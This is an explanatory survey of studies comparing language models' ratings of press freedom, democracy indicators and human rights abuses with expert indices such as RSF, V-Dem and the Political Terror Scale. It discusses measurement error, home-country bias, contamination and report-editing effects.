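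For every model except Falcon, the trend nearly disappears or changes direction. In the paper's other set of answers for the 180 countries, it nearly disappears for Falcon too, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.04 for all six models. The imperfect correlation between the models' scores and the experts' seems to explain most of the apparent extra harshness towards free countries. The paper doesn't report these correlations, but they show that even the best model's category scores follow the experts' only moderately well. However, the correlations mix differences between countries with differences between categories, and overall scores might agree better.

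This does not rule out compression, because random error in a model's own scores widens their spread and can hide it. To measure that error, researchers would have to give each model the whole survey several times. They could then estimate *c* using a second expert measure, such as V-Dem's ratings of media censorship. The calculation divides the covariance of the model's scores with V-Dem's (how far the two sets vary together) by the covariance of RSF's scores with V-Dem's. Random error in RSF's index then cancels out, provided that V-Dem's experts do not share mistakes with RSF's respondents or with the model. A result near 1 would mean that the original slope came from noise, and one well below 1 would mean real compression. If the model were especially harsh on free countries, a graph of its scores against real press freedom would also bend downwards near the top, whereas ordinary compression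 would leave it straight.

Newer models do compress differences between societies on at least one other subject, everyday manners. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against the ratings of more than 25,000 people. The models' estimates varied between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did. Within a society, the models spread their ratings of different situations more widely than people did, so a general avoidance of extreme numbers does not explain the compression. The models may hold little information about individual societies, or the prompts may have failed to draw out the information they hold. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Everyday manners are also probably less well documented than press freedom.

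### The self-criticism hypothesis

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the pattern they found comes from the models' training data. Journalists in free countries can report on threats to the press, and bad news spreads further than good news, so the data may contain a great deal of criticism of those countries. Repressive governments suppress such reporting, which would leave a model with less evidence against them. This remains a hypothesis, because the study did not examine any training data or count critical articles. If the slope is mostly due to noise, the hypothesis also has less to explain.

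Censorship may still affect ChatGPT's ratings by reducing the criticism in its training data, but this does not explain the general gap well. ChatGPT underrated about 175 of the 180 countries, which must include many repressive ones. If missing criticism were the main influence on its ratings, it should have overrated those countries. Censorship also doesn't keep out all criticism, because foreign reporters, exiles and groups such as RSF publish a lot about countries like China. Missing criticism may better explain the ratings of small repressive countries that few outsiders write about.

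A direct test would compare countries with the same expert score but different amounts of published criticism of their press conditions. If Loaiza and colleagues are right, the models should give lower scores to the countries with more criticism. Neither noise in the expert scores nor a scale compressed equally for all countries would produce that difference.

### Home countries

Loaiza and colleagues measured home-country bias by comparing how far each model's scores differed from the experts' for its developer's country and for other countries. A model that underrates other countries by 17 points and its home country by 9 has a bias of +8, even though it still rates its home country lower than the experts do. The main text reports biases of 11.49 points for DeepSeek, 9.53 for Gemini, 9.2 for Qwen, 8.06 for ChatGPT and 1.9 for Falcon, but the appendix gives quite different figures for the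 same models. The direction of Mistral's bias is unclear because the main text reports +2.29 towards France, while a figure caption describes Mistral as the only model with a negative bias.

The choice of baseline may explain much of this. The appendix figures seem to compare the home country's gap with the model's average gap, but the paper's definition of home-country bias also accounts for how free the country is. The last column below includes that adjustment, based on the lines fitted for each model and RSF's 2024 scores of about 23 for China, 31 for the Emirates, 67 for the United States and 79 for France.

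| Model and home country | Bias in main text | Bias in appendix | Appendix figure adjusted for press freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, China | 11.5 | 26.5 | 20.6 |
| Gemini, United States | 9.5 | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| ChatGPT, United States | 8.1 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Falcon, Emirates | 1.9 | 18.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral, France | 2.3 | −2.9 | 4.3 |

The adjusted figures are close to the main text for Gemini, ChatGPT and Falcon, and have the same sign for Mistral. Mistral's gap for France was about −15, which is larger than its average gap of −12 but smaller than the −19 its line predicts for a country as free as France. Both descriptions could therefore be correct. DeepSeek's 11.49 is still unexplained. The main text also reports that DeepSeek rated China nearly 20 points above RSF, which fits the appendix figure of 26.5 much better.

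The paper presents most of these biases as highly statistically significant, but each model has only one home country. The reported standard errors reflect how precisely the study measured a model's average gap elsewhere, not how much the gap varies between countries. For ChatGPT, the standard error of 0.776 across 179 countries implies a standard deviation of about 10 points (0.776 × √179). ChatGPT must therefore have treated many foreign countries at least as favourably as it treated the United States. DeepSeek's rating of China is much more unusual, about two standard deviations from what its line predicts. According to the appendix, Qwen was also relatively favourable to the United States and the Emirates, so its leniency towards China may not be specific to its home country.

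These measured biases also depend on the edition of the index. The United States has since dropped to 64th place, according to GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists. If an American model's answers stayed the same while the experts' score for the United States fell, the model's measured home-country bias would grow.

Loaiza and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training data and from tuning on human preferences, but their survey cannot test either explanation. Experiments that change the training data can do so, and *State media control influences large language models* (2026) addresses the influence of state media.

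## Comparison with experts on democracy indicators

Unlike RSF, V-Dem publishes a score for every country on every question, so researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare the answers one by one. Two teams have done this with five models. Four of the models rated countries somewhat lower than the experts did, one rated them much higher, and all five did worse on scores that had changed since the year before. The first two models tested differed most from the experts on countries where the experts disagree with each other. This is hard to reconcile with the press freedom results, in which models seemed harshest on the freest countries.

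### An early attempt

Months after ChatGPT's release, Xavier Márquez had GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude rate how far countries had achieved electoral democracy in a given year (*Using Large Language Models to generate democracy scores*, 2023). The prompt contained V-Dem's definition and asked for a score from 0 to 10. GPT-3.5 rated about 1,600 combinations of country and year for $1.59. On a scale from 0 to 1, the root mean square error against one of V-Dem's indices was 0.13 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 for Claude.

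GPT-3.5's ratings were closest to V-Dem's for established democracies such as Sweden, and Claude's were closest for countries that had been undemocratic throughout. Both models had trouble rating countries that hold elections but have serious democratic defects, which human coders also find hard to rate. Claude sometimes gave a middling score at any sign of imperfection, and it had difficulty detecting transitions to or from democracy.

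Márquez also read the models' reasons for their Venezuela scores. GPT-3.5 described elections in 1975, 1980, 1985 and 1995, but the country held none in those years. Both models wrote that Venezuela held its first democratic election in many years in 1990. There was no election that year, and Venezuelans had been voting regularly for decades. Some of the scores were still plausible, but Márquez advised against using them in research yet. He also acknowledged that their agreement with V-Dem might be due to contamination.

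### GPT-4o and Llama answer V-Dem's questions

Weidmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B on V-Dem's individual questions rather than one overall score. They took 53 questions that V-Dem's experts answer by judgement, leaving out purely factual ones, and asked each about 171 countries in 2023. Each prompt gave V-Dem's question and answer options word for word and asked for only a number. The models had to answer from recall, since they were given only the country's name and the year. Llama failed to answer 129 of the 9,063 questions and GPT-4o only 5. The exercise cost less than €150, while they estimate that human coders would have cost tens of thousands of euros.

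GPT-4o's answers were 0.28 scale points below V-Dem's on average, and Llama's were 0.5 above. Most of V-Dem's questions have five answers, from 0 to 4, so these gaps are roughly 7 and 12 per cent of the scale's range. GPT-4o's average rating was lower than V-Dem's for about 80 per cent of countries, and Llama's was higher for 97 per cent. Weidmann and colleagues call these tendencies "attitudes", but the data do not show what caused them.

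The average correlation with V-Dem was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. Weidmann and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each country, across its 53 questions, and then averaged the results. The figures therefore measure how well the models order the stronger and weaker points within a country, and a model could do well on this measure even if it rated Norway below North Korea. For example, if the experts give a country 1 for media bias, 2 for the independence of its courts and 3 for the freedom to form parties, a model that answers 0, 1 and 2 has a correlation of 1 with them, even though each of its ratings is one point lower.

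ChatGPT's correlation of 0.76 on press freedom does not mean that models do better on that subject. It includes the large differences between countries, which are easier to get right than the differences between institutions within one country. However, the varying length of the answer scales probably raises the V-Dem figures somewhat. A very free country with the top answer on every question would have codes of 3 on some questions, 4 on most and 5 on a few. A model that always chose the top answer would reproduce this pattern without any information about the country's institutions.

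### Countries on which the experts disagree

In the March 2025 preprint, Weidmann and colleagues measured how much V-Dem's experts disagreed about each country. About six experts answered each question, and the standard deviation of their answers averaged about 0.25 for Denmark and Switzerland and about 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya. Experts disagreed more about poorer and less democratic countries. The published version measures disagreement by the width of V-Dem's uncertainty ranges and describes the same pattern. GPT-4o and Llama both nearly matched the experts on countries where the experts agreed. The more the experts disagreed, the further GPT-4o's ratings fell below theirs and the further Llama's rose above them.

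Part of Llama's pattern is unavoidable because Denmark's codes are already close to the top of the scale, leaving even a very generous rater little room to overrate it. GPT-4o's pattern is more convincing because the limits of the scale work against it. GPT-4o had plenty of room to underrate Denmark and less room to underrate Libya, yet it underrated countries like Libya.

Weidmann and colleagues suggest in the preprint that language models have less information about countries outside the West. That alone would make a model's answers more erratic, but not consistently too low or too high. To produce one-sided errors, each model would also need to fall back on a typical answer when it has little information, a low one for GPT-4o and a high one for Llama. This is possible, but the study did not test it.

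Weidmann and colleagues ran a small check on two countries where one of the models performed poorly. They chose four questions about things that are easy to observe, such as whether the government bans parties, and four about things that texts rarely discuss, such as whether political power depends on wealth. If missing information were the main problem, the errors should have been larger on the second four, but they were not. Llama overrated El Salvador on both kinds of question, and GPT-4o underrated Niger on both. The army overthrew Niger's elected government in July 2023, so some of the underrating may come from how a rater weighs the months before the coup against those after it. Eight questions on two countries are also too few to rule out missing information as the main problem.

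### Why averaging the two models worked

When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the two models' answers, the mean gap shrank to about 0.1 and no longer grew with expert disagreement. The reason is simple arithmetic. The gap of an average is the average of the gaps:

(−0.28 + 0.50)/2 = +0.11.

The two models erred in opposite directions, and both erred more on the difficult countries, so their errors largely cancelled out in both easy and difficult countries. The same was true for scores that had changed between 2022 and 2023.

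Other models may all err in the same direction, in which case averaging them would not cancel their errors. All six models in Loaiza and colleagues' press freedom study rated countries too low on average, with a mean gap of −13.9 points, so an average of all six would also have been 13.9 points too low. Weidmann and colleagues recognise that researchers must measure each model's tendency to rate too high or too low before combining models. This requires expert ratings, and researchers who have those can correct the average without a second model. For example, they could add 0.28 to each of GPT-4o's answers. Neither combining models nor adding a constant is certain to work for another year, another subject or the next version of the model.

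Averaging also did little for the models' picture of each country's strengths and weaknesses. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, recalculated the results from the published answers and found a correlation of 0.64 for the average of the two models, against 0.63 for GPT-4o alone. (The original paper gives 0.64 for GPT-4o.)

### A replication with newer models

Denney and DiGiuseppe, two political scientists at Leiden University, put the same 53 questions to three newer models in September 2026. GPT-6 Luna is one of OpenAI's cheaper models, and Qwen3.8-27B is a Chinese model with downloadable weights. JEV, from the company TypeSafe, takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each one, rather than writing text. TypeSafe hasn't published how JEV works.

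| Model | Correlation within countries | Mean gap | Same code as V-Dem | Same code, where V-Dem's code changed from 2022 | Within one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 0.68 | −0.16 | 54% | 36% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.63 | −0.09 | 52% | 38% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | −0.28 | 49% | 36% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.59 | −0.17 | 51% | 35% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.50 | +0.50 | 46% | 29% | 82% |

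All three newer models rated countries lower than the experts did, so averaging their ratings would leave a gap of −0.14, which is worse than Luna's alone. Llama now looks like the exception, and averaging worked only because Llama was included.

Luna's mean gap is a third of GPT-4o's, but its correlation is the same. It seems to rate less harshly overall than GPT-4o but to be no better at identifying which institutions are weak in which country. The price has fallen much more than the errors. At the batch rates that Denney and DiGiuseppe list, answering all 9,063 questions with Luna would cost about 11 US cents.

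They also found an inexpensive way to improve the correlations, which is to replace a model's most probable answer with the average of its possible answers, weighted by probability. If a model gives a probability of 15 per cent to answer 1, 45 per cent to answer 2 and 40 per cent to answer 3, its most probable answer is 2, but the weighted average is 2.25, which reflects that 3 was nearly as likely. Using the weighted average raised JEV's correlation from 0.68 to 0.75 and Qwen's from 0.59 to 0.67, but the gaps became slightly larger.

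This works only if a model's probabilities contain useful information, and Luna's contained little. Luna gave its chosen answers an average probability of 91 per cent, but they matched V-Dem's code only 52 per cent of the time. Its probabilities also did little to separate doubtful answers from reliable ones. When a matching answer was paired at random with a non-matching one, the matching answer had the higher probability 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. JEV's probabilities were much closer to its actual rate of agreement.

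### Codes that changed, and contamination

V-Dem's code for 2023 differed from its code for 2022 in 877 of the 9,041 cases that Denney and DiGiuseppe could score, or about 10 per cent. Every model matched V-Dem less often on these cases than on the rest. Luna, for example, matched V-Dem in 38 per cent of the changed cases and, by implication, in about 54 per cent of the others.

A simple baseline, copying V-Dem's 2022 codes for 2023, would have matched about 90 per cent of all the codes, far more than any of the models did. But it would have matched none of the codes that changed, and those changes are the reason for publishing a new edition every year. A high overall rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that a rater notices change.

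It isn't clear why the models did worse on changed codes. GPT-4o and Llama may have had too little training data about recent events, but this is unlikely to explain the newer models' results, since their developers had three more years of text about 2023. Luna still matched only 2 percentage points more of the changed codes than GPT-4o did.

Some of the changed codes may be borderline. V-Dem derives each whole-number code from a continuous estimate, so a tiny shift in the estimate can turn a 2 into a 3. A rater who answers 2 in such a case may not have missed any event. Counting how often the models' wrong answers matched the 2022 code would help separate outdated answers from borderline ones.

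The changed codes also help to check for contamination. GPT-4o and Llama cannot have memorised the codes for 2023, which V-Dem published after their training data ended. But the 2022 codes had been online since the previous edition, and 90 per cent of them stayed the same, so a model that had memorised them could have matched most of the 2023 codes by repeating them. Memory of old scores could not have helped these two models on the 877 codes that changed, where GPT-4o matched V-Dem 36 per cent of the time and Llama 29 per cent.

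Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that the newer models had a further advantage, because the 2023 codes were public before developers trained those models. But if the models had memorised the dataset, they should have matched far more than about half the codes and done about as well on the changed codes as on the rest. Large-scale memorisation therefore seems unlikely, though the models may have learned the experts' general verdicts from other texts.

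Denney and DiGiuseppe tried to measure contamination on a related task, in which JEV placed European parties on a left–right scale from their names alone. If JEV was repeating a well-known expert survey, it should have done better on parties that the survey covers. Its placements did match a separate source, scores based on party manifestos, more closely for covered parties (a correlation of 0.62) than for the others (0.47). But most of the uncovered parties were in countries that the survey had left out, and JEV may have had less information about those countries. The same problem would affect a similar test on democracy scores, since small countries get less attention both from the indices and elsewhere.

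### Twelve countries over two centuries

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) is a much smaller study that tracks change over a longer period. Four models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older Qwen-2.5-72B) rated the power of the state and of civil society in twelve countries, decade by decade, up to 2020. The two dimensions come from *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the two powers balance each other. For each decade, each model first listed the main events and trends, then gave scores from 0 to 10, with its scores for earlier decades in the prompt.

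Songhori correlated Claude's scores for civil society with a V-Dem index, and also correlated the changes in each from one decade to the next.

| Country | Decades | Correlation of scores | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 14 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| France | 24 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Chile | 21 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| United States | 24 | −0.10 | 0.26 |
| Average of all twelve countries | | 0.49 | 0.36 |

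French civil society is much stronger than it was in 1789, and any two sets of scores that reflect this will correlate highly, even if they disagree about every turning point. Comparing the changes removes this shared trend. The result for the United States has a different cause. V-Dem's index for the country is high and almost flat throughout, so there is little variation for the scores to correlate with. Five of the twelve countries have only six to eight decades of data, so their figures, and to some extent the averages, are imprecise.

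For state power, the average correlation was 0.40 for the scores and 0.17 for the changes. This is weak evidence against Claude, because the V-Dem indicator that Songhori used measures the state's authority over its territory. That indicator barely changes in established states, and the models were rating something broader, including taxation and administration.

The four models agreed fairly well about the changes. Songhori measured this using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.68 for state power. For civil society, it was 0.66 in the paper's table but 0.70 in its text. Translating the prompts into Chinese, Persian, French, Spanish or Arabic for five of the countries moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points out of 10, although the models often still wrote their reasoning in English.

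Such agreement can come from the historical record or from relying on the same books about it. In Songhori's appendix, Claude's list of events for Britain in 1829–1838 ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of Britain moving within the corridor. When Claude then places Britain inside the corridor, it may be repeating the book's claim rather than testing it. Songhori therefore treats agreement with V-Dem as consistency with expert opinion, not as proof of accuracy.

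### The United States since 2023

The tests on V-Dem's questions stop at 2023, and missing later changes can lead to large errors. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), describes the steepest one-year decline in the United States since the data begin in 1789. The report uses the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds the rule of law and checks on the executive to V-Dem's measure of electoral democracy. The US score was 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025. In 2025 alone, the score fell by 24 per cent, the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179, and V-Dem no longer classed it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years.

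A model that matched the experts' 2023 rating of the United States exactly but had no later information would rate the country 0.22 too high in 2025. That error, 22 points out of 100, is about three times GPT-4o's average gap on V-Dem's questions. Users rarely name a year when they ask how democratic the United States is, so they would have no reason to suspect that the answer was two years old.

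The experts' scores also lag behind events. V-Dem reassesses its questions about elections only in election years, so the US scores for 2025 still describe the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues consider free and fair. If a model rated US elections lower than V-Dem did for 2025, the gap might reflect something V-Dem had not yet scored.

Web search could make a model's answers more current, but no one seems to have published a test of a leading model with web search on V-Dem's questions, though Maerz has proposed a pilot with a web-enabled OpenAI model. Denney and DiGiuseppe gave their models no web access and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that Luna and Qwen can do before answering. Their results are a good guide to how well a cheap model rates thousands of cases. They don't show the accuracy of the strongest models, which probably hold more information about small countries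 and can check it against recent reports.

Better models won't necessarily agree much more with V-Dem, because the experts don't fully agree with each other. A useful comparison would be how often a single V-Dem expert's answer matches the final code based on the other experts' answers. If that rate is 60 per cent, JEV's 54 per cent is close to human performance, but if it is 85 per cent, JEV is well below it. Researchers could calculate the rate from the experts' individual answers without running any new model.

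### Why the press freedom results look different

Both sets of comparisons suggest that language models tend to be harsher than experts. Of the eleven models in the press freedom study and the two studies of V-Dem's questions, ten rated countries lower than the experts did on average. The results differ on where the gap is largest. GPT-4o nearly matched V-Dem's experts on countries such as Denmark but was harsher than they were on poorer, less democratic ones. On press freedom, the line fitted to ChatGPT's results puts its rating about 23 points below that of RSF's experts for a country they score at 90.

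Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers plotted their results. Loaiza and colleagues plotted the gap against the expert score itself, and random error in the expert scores makes such a trend look steeper than it is. Weidmann and colleagues plotted the gap against the experts' disagreement. But this difference in method can't explain all of the contrast, because ChatGPT rated 97 per cent of countries below RSF's score, and these must include nearly all of the freest ones.

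The wording of the answers is a more likely cause. V-Dem describes what each answer means. Its second-best answer on academic freedom, for example, applies where there are few limitations and any sanctions tend to be "infrequent and soft". RSF's survey offers "Yes, completely" and "Yes, somewhat" without defining the difference. A model that avoids the word "completely" would score 25 points below the experts on every question where they chose the best answer. Experts choose the best answer mostly in free countries, so the gap would grow with freedom even if the model had no bias specific to those countries.

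RSF's survey also has a "No opinion" option, which Loaiza and colleagues scored as 50. If a model chose it for a tenth of the questions, a country that would otherwise score 90 would get 86, and one that would otherwise score 20 would get 23. V-Dem's questions have no such option, so a model has to give a rating.

The difference in subject may also matter, because the 53 questions cover elections, courts, parliaments, parties and civil society as well as the media. If models rate free countries more harshly on the press than on other subjects, as Loaiza and colleagues' hypothesis about media self-criticism implies, the average over all 53 questions could hide this. The press freedom study also used GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, did not include Llama, and named no year in its prompts, whereas the V-Dem prompts specified 2023.

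Researchers could test the effect of the subject now, because Weidmann and colleagues have published their data. For V-Dem's questions about the media, they would plot the gap between GPT-4o's scores and the experts' scores against the average of the two, as Bland and Altman recommend. If GPT-4o scored free countries lower than the experts did on the media but not on courts or elections, the subject would be the better explanation. If it matched the experts on the media too, the answer options would be the leading explanation. Researchers could then test the options by giving one model RSF's questions twice, once with the original options and once with a full description of each answer.

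## Assessing human rights abuses from documents

Researchers who score human rights abuses usually work from documents. Every year the US State Department, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch publish reports on individual countries, and trained coders read each report and give it a score. A language model can do the same task, but its scores, like the coders', will miss whatever the report leaves out.

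### From a report to a score

The Political Terror Scale (PTS) goes back to 1976 and measures violence by states against people on their territory. *The Political Terror Scale (PTS) Codebook* (Haschke, 2025) explains that coders give each report a score from 1 to 5. At level 1 the rule of law is secure and torture is rare, while at level 5 terror reaches the whole population. An allegation counts only if the act took place inside the country during the year the report covers, and if the state or someone acting with its consent was responsible. The act must also violate physical integrity, for example through torture, killing, disappearance or arbitrary detention.

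CIRIGHTS, the successor to an older dataset called CIRI, also uses such reports but gives each country separate scores for different rights, such as one for torture and another for disappearances. Scores for these two rights range from 0 (frequent abuse) to 2 (none). Wood and Gibney (2010), in *The Political Terror Scale (PTS)*, objected that CIRI claimed more precision than its sources allow. They were arguing for a rival scale, but their objection has some merit, because most reports describe abuses in words such as "common" or "isolated" and give no counts.

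Here is an invented report on the invented country of Corvenia in 2024:

> Lawyers documented 26 cases in which police beat suspects during questioning. In March, police shot dead an unarmed demonstrator. Authorities held nine opposition activists for up to three months without charge. In June, a court jailed two officers for killing a prisoner in 2021. Separatist rebels killed 14 villagers. Austrian prosecutors blamed Corvenian agents for the murder of an exile in Vienna. Prisons were overcrowded and short of food. Censors closed two newspapers.

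A PTS coder first decides which allegations count.

| Allegation | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 beatings by police | Yes | State agents, in 2024, inside the country |
| Demonstrator shot dead | Yes | Unlawful killing by police |
| Nine activists held without charge | Yes | Arbitrary detention |
| Prisoner killed in 2021 | No | Wrong year, although the trial was in 2024 |
| 14 villagers killed by rebels | No | The rebels do not act for the state |
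| Exile murdered in Vienna | No | Outside the country |
| Overcrowding and lack of food | No | No sign that officials withheld food on purpose |
| Newspapers closed | No | Censorship does not violate physical integrity |

The coder then weighs how serious the remaining abuses are, how often they happen and how much of the population they threaten. Corvenia's one killing counts most heavily, but the police seem to target suspects and opponents rather than the general public. Level 2 describes limited political imprisonment where beatings are the exception, while level 3 describes extensive political imprisonment where brutality may be common. Nine detained activists fit level 2. The 26 beatings are harder to place, since they could be exceptions or the reported part of a common practice. Haschke tells coders who hesitate between two levels to choose the lower one, so Corvenia gets a 2. If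 the report had said that police "routinely" beat suspects, the coder would have had good reason to give a 3.

At least two people code every report, and their scores match in about 80 per cent of cases. They settle the rest by discussion or bring in a third coder. Some matches would occur by chance. According to the Political Terror Scale, the 198 State Department reports on 2024 produced these scores:

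| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 65 | 46 | 50 | 24 | 13 |

Two coders who assigned levels at random in these proportions would agree about 24 per cent of the time. The human coders agreed 80 per cent of the time, which is about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect agreement [(80 − 24)/(100 − 24) ≈ 0.74].

With the same distribution, a weak model could easily look good without reading any reports. A model that gave every country a 1 would match 33 per cent of the scores, and one that gave every country a 2 would be within one level of the right score for 81 per cent of the reports.

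### Errors that come with the report

A country's score changes more often when the document changes than when the coder does. The Political Terror Scale's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares scores based on Amnesty's and the State Department's 2006 reports. The scores matched for two thirds of countries and differed by one level for almost all the others. Two coders reading the same report agree 80 per cent of the time.

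Larger differences between the sources can be misleading, because the organisations cover different countries. For 2024, 38 per cent of the countries in Human Rights Watch's reports fell on the two worst levels, compared with 19 per cent in the State Department's. These shares represent similar numbers of countries, 39 and 37. Human Rights Watch covered only 104 countries and probably left out many of the peaceful ones.

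The Political Terror Scale's *Documentation* states that coders score countries as if the reports were accurate and complete. They therefore treat an unreported abuse as if it did not happen, and governments have strong reasons to keep abuses out of the reports. Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, modelled a government that decides whether to repress activists and whether to hide the repression. When hiding becomes easier, the government hides more of its repression. It also represses more, because secret repression is less likely to set off protests, so documented abuse can fall while total abuse rises.

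A related problem is that better reporting can make a country look worse, as the political scientists Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink pointed out in 2013. A new monitoring group may document more beatings in a year when the police beat fewer people. These invented figures show both problems.

| What changed | Beatings, year 1 | Documented, year 1 | Beatings, year 2 | Documented, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
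| Police learn to leave no marks | 200 | 100 | 260 | 52 |
| A monitoring group opens an office | 200 | 40 | 150 | 90 |

A coder would see an improvement in the first country and a decline in the second, and would be wrong both times.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. Using records from Brazil's truth commission, Titova and colleagues found that revealed and concealed repression were negatively correlated under the military regime. In their estimates for Russia from 2020 to 2025, documented repression rose, much as it did in Freedom House's and V-Dem's data, but total repression was close to its maximum throughout. This would mean that Russia was about as repressive in 2020 as in 2025 but hid more of it in 2020. The estimate of total repression depends on their model's assumptions and on opinion surveys in an authoritarian country, so it is much less certain than the trend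 in documented cases.

Standards for what counts as abuse can also rise. As Titova and colleagues recount, Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that the people who write and score the reports may classify acts as abuse that their predecessors would not have. A country whose police behaved the same way for forty years would then appear to get worse. Other researchers dispute how much of the trend this explains. Their debate resembles the one about whether democracy experts have become too pessimistic.

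### The State Department's 2025 cuts

Staff had largely completed the State Department's human rights reports on 2024 under the Biden administration, but the department published them in August 2025. It had "adjusted" them to fit the new administration's executive orders, according to a note cited in CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*. The reports criticized the United Kingdom and Germany more harshly than before. Psaledakis and Pamuk (2025), writing for Reuters, found much softer criticism of El Salvador and Israel, both partners of President Trump.

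WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* reports that editors were ordered to remove roughly two thirds of the content. Some of the deleted topics, such as fair trials and government corruption, would not affect PTS scores because the PTS does not cover them, though they matter for broader datasets such as CIRIGHTS. Other cuts affect the PTS directly. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites reports that editors were also told to drop the section on prison conditions and limit the number of abuse cases in each remaining section.

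Suppose an editor had treated the Corvenia report this way, keeping one of the 26 beatings as an illustration and deleting the mention of the activists. A coder would have read about one beating and one killing, and could reasonably have given the country a score of 1. A language model that followed the codebook perfectly would have done the same.

Researchers could estimate the effect of the cuts by subtracting each country's Amnesty score from its State Department score and checking whether the difference changed in 2024. If the State Department's scores fell relative to Amnesty's mainly for US partners, the cuts would be the likely cause. The comparison would miss abuses that disappeared from both sources.

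The reports would be difficult to replace. The Center for Gender and Refugee Studies (2025) notes that readers had generally considered them credible and neutral, despite scrutiny over the years. Freedom House points out that few private organisations have comparable funding or a network of embassies, and that many of the groups the reports used to cite have lost federal money and cut back their work. US asylum officers and immigration judges also rely on the reports, so an omission can affect an individual asylum claim as well as a dataset.

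### Machines as coders

The dispute about changing standards led to an early use of machine learning on these texts. In *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs* (2019), Greene, Park and Colaresi reasoned that if coders had always applied the same standard, the relationship between a report's words and its score would be the same in every period. They trained a range of algorithms to predict scores from the text of either older or newer reports, and compared their accuracy. The results were consistent with standards that had changed over time, but changes in how the reports were written could also contribute to such a pattern.

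A language model might help with this problem, because a single version could read every report since 1976 with identical instructions. That would remove any drift in the coders' standards, but not in the standards of the people who wrote the reports, since a model cannot score a beating that an author in 1980 thought too ordinary to mention. The version would also have to stay available, which is easier to guarantee for models with downloadable weights than for commercial chatbots.

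A specialized model can classify texts more accurately than general-purpose ones. *ConfliBERT* (Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on 33.7 gigabytes of text about politics and conflict. After further training on specific tasks, it classified texts about political violence more accurately than three general models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, and ran hundreds of times faster. The general models were fairly small ones from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist. The tests also used news and terrorism records, and identifying a bombing in a news story is simpler than deciding whether a year of scattered allegations amounts to level 3 on the PTS. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a model would agree with PTS coders.

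Brandt and colleagues note that software often takes an event's date from the article's date, which may be wrong, and that people's roles and affiliations change. Mistakes about dates or affiliations would also matter for the PTS, where a killing from an earlier year or by a rebel group should not count.

Haschke's examples include several cases that a sensible reader would score wrongly without knowing the rules. The Houthis controlled Yemen's capital in 2019, but their arbitrary arrests do not count towards Yemen's score because the Houthis were not the internationally recognised government. The PTS also leaves out capital punishment, so the 177 people Saudi Arabia had executed by mid-November of that year do not affect its score. A model that counted these executions might describe life in Saudi Arabia better but give a less accurate PTS score. Researchers would need to look at individual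 disagreements to tell such cases from misreadings of the documents.

A model may also draw on information about the country from its training data. The codebook instructs human coders to ignore their own knowledge, and a prompt can include the same instruction, but it may not work. If a model gave El Salvador a 4 after reading a report that supported only a 2, the score might reflect other sources in the training data, or even the PTS scores from earlier years. The score might be more accurate as a result, but nobody could trace it to the document. Researchers can check for this by giving the model the same report under two different country names. Any difference in the scores would have to come from the name.

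### Whether models apply a steady standard

Scoring every report with one model would make the scores more comparable only if the model scored similar acts the same way each time. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of consistency in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* They asked eleven models how strongly they endorsed a government's restrictions on people's rights, and varied the language, the circumstances and the form of the answer.

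GPT-4.1 wrote 144 scenarios covering 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For each article, the scenarios described a mild and a severe restriction in each of three settings: normal times, civil unrest and a natural disaster. In one severe case, a government makes hurricane victims in its shelters wear wristbands that track their movements. Google Translate translated the scenarios into seven other languages, bringing the total to 1,152. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They either chose a number or wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 then placed on the scale. The experiments ran between June and October 2025.

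Most models gave restrictions higher approval ratings in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's ratings varied most across languages, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The paper reports more detailed figures for a second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
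| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 3.27 | 3.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

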